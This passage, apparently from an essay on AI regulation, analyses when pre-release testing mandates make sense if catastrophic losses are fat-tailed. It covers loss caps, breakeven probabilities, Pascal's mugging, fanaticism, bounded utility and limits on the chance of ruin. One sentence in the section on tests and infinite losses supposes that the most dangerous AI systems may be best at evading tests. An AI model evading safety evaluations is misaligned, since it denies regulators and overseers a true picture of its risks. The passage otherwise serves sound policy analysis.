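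Testing to learn about a system also becomes pointless. A pass lowers p but leaves it above zero, so the expected loss from release is still infinite and the regulator should withhold the system whatever the result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many clean trials a regulator needs, given how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times worse and the regulator starts from even odds, it needs at least 915 trials when an unsafe model does harm in one trial in 100, and 92,097 when it does harm in one in 10,000. The number of trials rises with that ratio, and no finite number is enough if the ratio is infinite.

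If a foreign developer might release an equally dangerous system anyway, the expected loss under a ban is also infinite, and most of the rules can't rank any of the three options above another.

### What a loss cap restores

A loss cap makes all these quantities finite again. Suppose that every catastrophe costs at least $1 billion, the threshold in several of the legal texts, and that losses above that follow a power law with an exponent of 1/2. A loss 100 times as large is then a tenth as likely. If the regulator counts every loss above a cap M as equal to M, the average loss in billions of dollars is

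2√M − 1.

With r at 20% and C at $2 billion, this gives:

| Loss cap | Average loss | Breakeven probability p* | A ban beats testing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $62 billion | 16% | 26% |
| $10 trillion | $199 billion | 5% | 10% |
| $100 trillion | $631 billion | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| $1,000 trillion | $2 trillion | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| $80,000 trillion | $18 trillion | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| None | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

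At a cap of $1 trillion, p* is 16% here, compared with 1% when every catastrophe costs the full $1 trillion, because half of these catastrophes cost less than $4 billion. (The probability p now covers any loss above $1 billion, so it could well be higher than the earlier range of 0.1% to 5%.)

With a cap of $10 trillion or less, a regulator who keeps that range would reject the mandate at almost every p. With a cap of $80,000 trillion, the same regulator would prefer the mandate to untested release at every p, and a ban to both at almost every p. The evidence about AI is the same in each row. So the regulator makes the decision by choosing the cap, and an agency that puts the cap in a technical appendix is hiding its most important judgement.

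The cap can matter less than this even when the uncapped average is infinite. With an exponent of 1, the average loss is infinite without a cap, but only about $8 billion with a cap of $1 trillion and $15 billion with a cap of $1,000 trillion. The mandate couldn't break even at any probability with the first cap, and would need a p of 67% with the second. A regulator should therefore check how fast the average grows as the cap rises, which matters more in practice than whether the uncapped average is infinite.

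Approving many systems doesn't make the average loss any more reliable as a guide. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed without much effort to control extreme risks. Diversification would then stop protecting insurers, because one loss could be larger than everything else they cover. With a tail exponent of 1/2, the largest of 10 catastrophes typically costs about $220 billion and the largest of 100 about $21 trillion. Ten times as many catastrophes make the worst one roughly 100 times as large, so premiums from new customers can't keep up.

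### Defensible ways to set the cap

One natural cap on losses is the death of everyone now alive, valued at $80,000 trillion. This cap is hard to call arbitrary, but it makes the result depend heavily on the tail exponent.

A regulator could instead cap the loss at the largest one that someone has described in detail and priced. The scenario method of Carpenter and colleagues could supply such figures. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, similarly uses "stressed loss", the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible. Stressed loss requires no probability, because it is meant to test whether an organisation could withstand the loss. Such a cap is easy to explain and to challenge, but it treats any larger loss as equal to the cap.

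Estimating the tail directly would be better if it were possible. *Testing the dismal theorem* shows that economists can estimate the tail's exponent from a finite sample to check whether an infinite average is plausible. Of the three climate models tested, two gave no support for the theorem, and the third supported it at low discount rates. A similar test for AI would have only invented scenarios as data, so it would measure how their writers imagine disasters.

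Theory has not yet established that losses from AI have an unbounded tail. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) gives a toy model in which losses stay limited until an AI system crosses a critical threshold, and may then grow without bound. The model shows how a heavy tail could arise, but the unlimited growth comes from assumptions about what happens near the threshold.

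Since there is no way to settle which cap is right, the most honest course is for the agency to set several in advance and publish the result for each. If the mandate passes under all of them, the choice of cap doesn't matter. If it passes only with a cap above $100 trillion, the agency should say that it requires the test mainly because of catastrophes on that scale, and explain why it expects the test to stop them.

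### Counting only the losses that testing prevents

So far the detection rate has been the same for catastrophes of every size, which favors the mandate. Suppose instead that the test stops 20% of systems that would cause losses below $1 trillion and none of those that would cause more. Only about 3% of catastrophes exceed $1 trillion, but with a cap of $1,000 trillion they account for more than 98% of the average loss. The test prevents none of these larger losses, so they don't count in its favor. The preventable part of the average is about $31 billion, which raises the breakeven probability from 0.5% to 33%. Raising or removing the cap would not change that probability.

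*R-BED* also distinguishes total loss from incremental loss, which is the loss with a system minus the loss in a stated alternative. A mandate should be judged by comparing losses with testing to losses without it. An agency that multiplies a large total loss by an average detection rate assumes that the test works equally well against every source of loss.

The assumption matters a lot in the far tail. If the test stopped just 1% of the systems that would cause losses above $1 trillion, the breakeven probability with a cap of $1,000 trillion would fall from 33% to about 8%. Without a cap, it would fall to zero, even if the test stopped only one in a billion of those systems, a rate that no experiment could distinguish from zero. Methods like the one that Li and colleagues propose can show that unseen kinds of failure are rare, but they can't show what share of the worst systems a test would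 stop.

A test could also make an infinite expected loss finite, but only by changing the shape of the tail. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, distinguishes three situations for a government deciding how much to spend against a fat-tailed danger:

- Expected welfare is finite whatever the government spends, so it can weigh costs and benefits as usual.
- Expected welfare is finite only if spending exceeds some level. The best amount is then at least that level, but may be well short of everything.
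- Expected welfare is minus infinity at every level of spending.

For the last case, Millner supposes that analysts cap how bad the worst outcome can be, find the best amount to spend, and then keep raising the cap. If the best amount converges as the cap rises, it converges to everything society has.

A test that stops 20% of catastrophic systems, however large the potential loss, belongs in the last case, because 80% of an infinite loss is still infinite. To leave a finite average loss, the test would have to miss a shrinking share of systems as the potential loss grew. If that share fell by a factor of ten with each tenfold rise in the loss, the remaining loss would average about $1 billion per catastrophe, even without a cap on losses. The evidence on testing gives little reason to expect this, since the most dangerous systems may also be the best at evading tests.

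### When the benefits are unbounded too

AI's benefits might also have an unbounded tail. Suppose that on top of the usual $20 billion, a system has a probability q of producing a breakthrough whose value follows the same power law as the losses. A 30-day delay destroys about 8% of that value. Without caps, the mandate prevents an infinite expected loss and destroys an infinite expected benefit. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the expected difference between testing and not testing doesn't exist.

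Caps restore it, but the regulator now has to choose two caps. The table gives the mandate's expected net benefit when p and q are both 1%.

| Cap on losses | Cap on benefits | Net benefit of the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 trillion | $1 trillion | +$1.9 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | $1,000 trillion | +$0.4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1,000 trillion | −$3.5 billion |

An advocate for either side can get the answer they prefer by choosing the caps. The fairest procedure is to set both caps at the same value and raise them together. As they rise, the fixed cost of testing becomes unimportant, and the mandate is better whenever p is more than about 40% of q. Nobody knows q either, so the uncertainty remains, but the regulator now has a comparison to argue about. Sunstein could not get one from breakeven analysis in his example where costs and benefits are both open-ended.

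There is a good reason to treat the two tails differently, however. Extra money matters less to people the more they have. With the utility function that Weitzman used and η set to 2, becoming infinitely rich would be worth only as much as avoiding the loss of half of today's consumption. So the benefits have limited value to the people who receive them, even if they are unlimited in dollars, but the harm from falling towards zero consumption has no limit. This argument is strong for wealth but much weaker for survival, because if an AI system might prevent extinction from some other cause, that benefit could be as large as the loss it threatens.

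### Pascal's mugging and the charge of fanaticism

A regulator who multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous losses is also open to manipulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. Pascal is almost sure the mugger is lying. But for any probability above zero that Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the deal worthwhile on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

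A company could try the same trick on a regulator by claiming that a rival's new spelling checker will cause a loss of $10^30. If the regulator gives the claim a probability of 1 in 10^15, the expected loss is $1,000 trillion, which would justify almost any test. If that weren't enough, the company could claim a larger loss.

Replying that larger claims deserve less belief works only if the probability falls faster than the claimed loss rises, which for a power law means an exponent above 1. Whether it falls that fast is what the dispute over fat tails is about, so the reply assumes the point in question. A better answer for the spelling checker is that there is no more reason to believe the claim than the opposite one, that *blocking* the program would cause a loss of $10^30.

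Worries about frontier models have more support than that, and a probability of 1% isn't tiny. But a high loss cap can make the average loss depend on tiny probabilities. With a cap of $1,000 trillion and p at 1%, the chance of a loss above $100 trillion is about 1 in 32,000, but those losses account for 84% of the average.

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it says to give up any sure good, however large, for even a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Someone guaranteed a $20 billion benefit might be offered a trade that makes it ten times as large but 1% less likely. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does each repetition of it. After 1,000 trades, the prize is unimaginably large, but the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000.

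Beckstead and Thomas call someone reckless if they accept every trade and stand by the result. Someone who stops at some point is timid, because they refuse a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining possibility is to accept each trade but still prefer the original $20 billion to the final gamble. Such preferences are not transitive, meaning A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

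Some philosophers conclude that fanaticism is the least bad choice. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that people who reject it must decline attractive trades and either rank similar gambles inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide their choices. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in full generality. These are serious arguments about an ideal theory, but a public agency has an additional reason to resist fanaticism, because companies and campaigners will try to exploit whatever rule it announces.

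### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest remedy is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. This also caps the losses considered, though the regulator may not realize it. In the power-law example with p at 1%, ignoring the worst cases once their combined probability drops to 1 in 10,000 sets the cap at $10 trillion. Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, raises the cap a hundredfold, to $1,000 trillion.

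The result also depends on how finely analysts divide the danger. Suppose a regulator ignores any risk less likely than one in a million. A 1% chance of catastrophe could consist of 20,000 separate routes, each with a one in 2 million chance, and a regulator who examined them one at a time would ignore them all. The threshold should therefore apply to the total probability of losses above a given size, including losses from routes that nobody has listed.

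A sharp threshold also gives strange results for probabilities close to it. A safeguard that lowered a probability from just above one in a million to just below would seem to remove the whole danger, while lowering it by the same amount again would be worth nothing.

### Bounding utility

Limiting how bad any outcome can be keeps every expected value finite without ignoring any probability. Millner favours this approach for climate change. He suggests a utility function in which consumption c has the value

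(ν + c/η)^(1 − η),

multiplied by a constant that makes more consumption better. A positive ν keeps marginal utility finite even at zero consumption. In his fat-tailed example, the price society would pay for a little guaranteed future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes above 1. That makes larger values of ν convenient. Millner accepts that someone still has to justify the choice on ethical grounds.

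He also cites a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky that, if utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable events can't change which of two options is better. He concludes that bounding utility completely solves the problem for choosing policies, even if the bound is very large. This seems too reassuring, because a larger bound lets less probable events change the decision. If the largest loss is $80,000 trillion and the test stops 20% of the systems that would cause it, a 1 in 8 million probability of that loss is enough to justify a $2 billion mandate.

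A tighter bound avoids this but makes very large catastrophes look too similar. Suppose the regulator scores a loss of L as L / (L + $10 trillion), so no score can exceed 1. Reducing a loss from $100,000 trillion to $1,000 trillion then lowers the score by about 0.01, the same as avoiding a loss of $100 billion, and few people would accept that these are equally valuable.

Wilkinson identifies another problem, which is that choices can depend on remote events they don't affect. If there is a limit to the total value of history, how much a further gain or loss matters depends on how close the total already is to that limit. A regulator might then need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to test an AI model.

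Even if each person's utility is bounded, society's total loss may be infinite. In an example based on Millner's model, each step up in risk aversion makes zero consumption ten times as bad, and each step has half as many people as the one before. Each step therefore adds five times as much to society's loss as the last, so the total is infinite although each person's loss is finite. The most risk-averse people dominate the total, however few they are. Limiting how risk-averse anyone can be would solve this, but the regulator would have to justify that limit as well as the bound on utility.

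### Limiting the chance of ruin

A regulator can limit the probability of the worst losses instead of averaging them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points to nuclear regulators, who require several layers of defence and continuous checks on the assumptions behind a safety case, rather than judging safety by expected outcomes. AI regulators could similarly require that the chance of a loss above $1 trillion be no more than, say, 1 in 1,000 per system. They could then compare expected costs and benefits for smaller losses, whose average is always finite.

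In the power-law example, an untested release meets this limit if p is below about 3.2%. If the test stops 20% of catastrophic systems of every size, a tested release meets it if p is below about 4%. The limit therefore gives a reason to require testing only in the narrow range between these values. Below that range, the mandate has to be justified on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, and above it the regulator should forbid the release.

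This approach works however fat the tail is, and it is probably the most practical of the remedies. But it treats all losses above the limit alike, so extinction counts no more than a loss of $1.1 trillion. The regulator could add a stricter limit for larger losses, though it would have even less evidence that a system met it. The limit also ignores what society gives up by forbidding a system, and someone has to choose the number.

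Small chances also add up. With ten releases a year, each carrying a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin, the chance of at least one such loss within a century is about 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, the regulator would have to limit each release's chance to about 1 in 100,000. It could then allow an untested system only if p were below about 0.03%, which is below the regulator's range. Even at p = 0.1%, it could allow the release only with a test that stopped at least 68% of the systems capable of causing such a loss.
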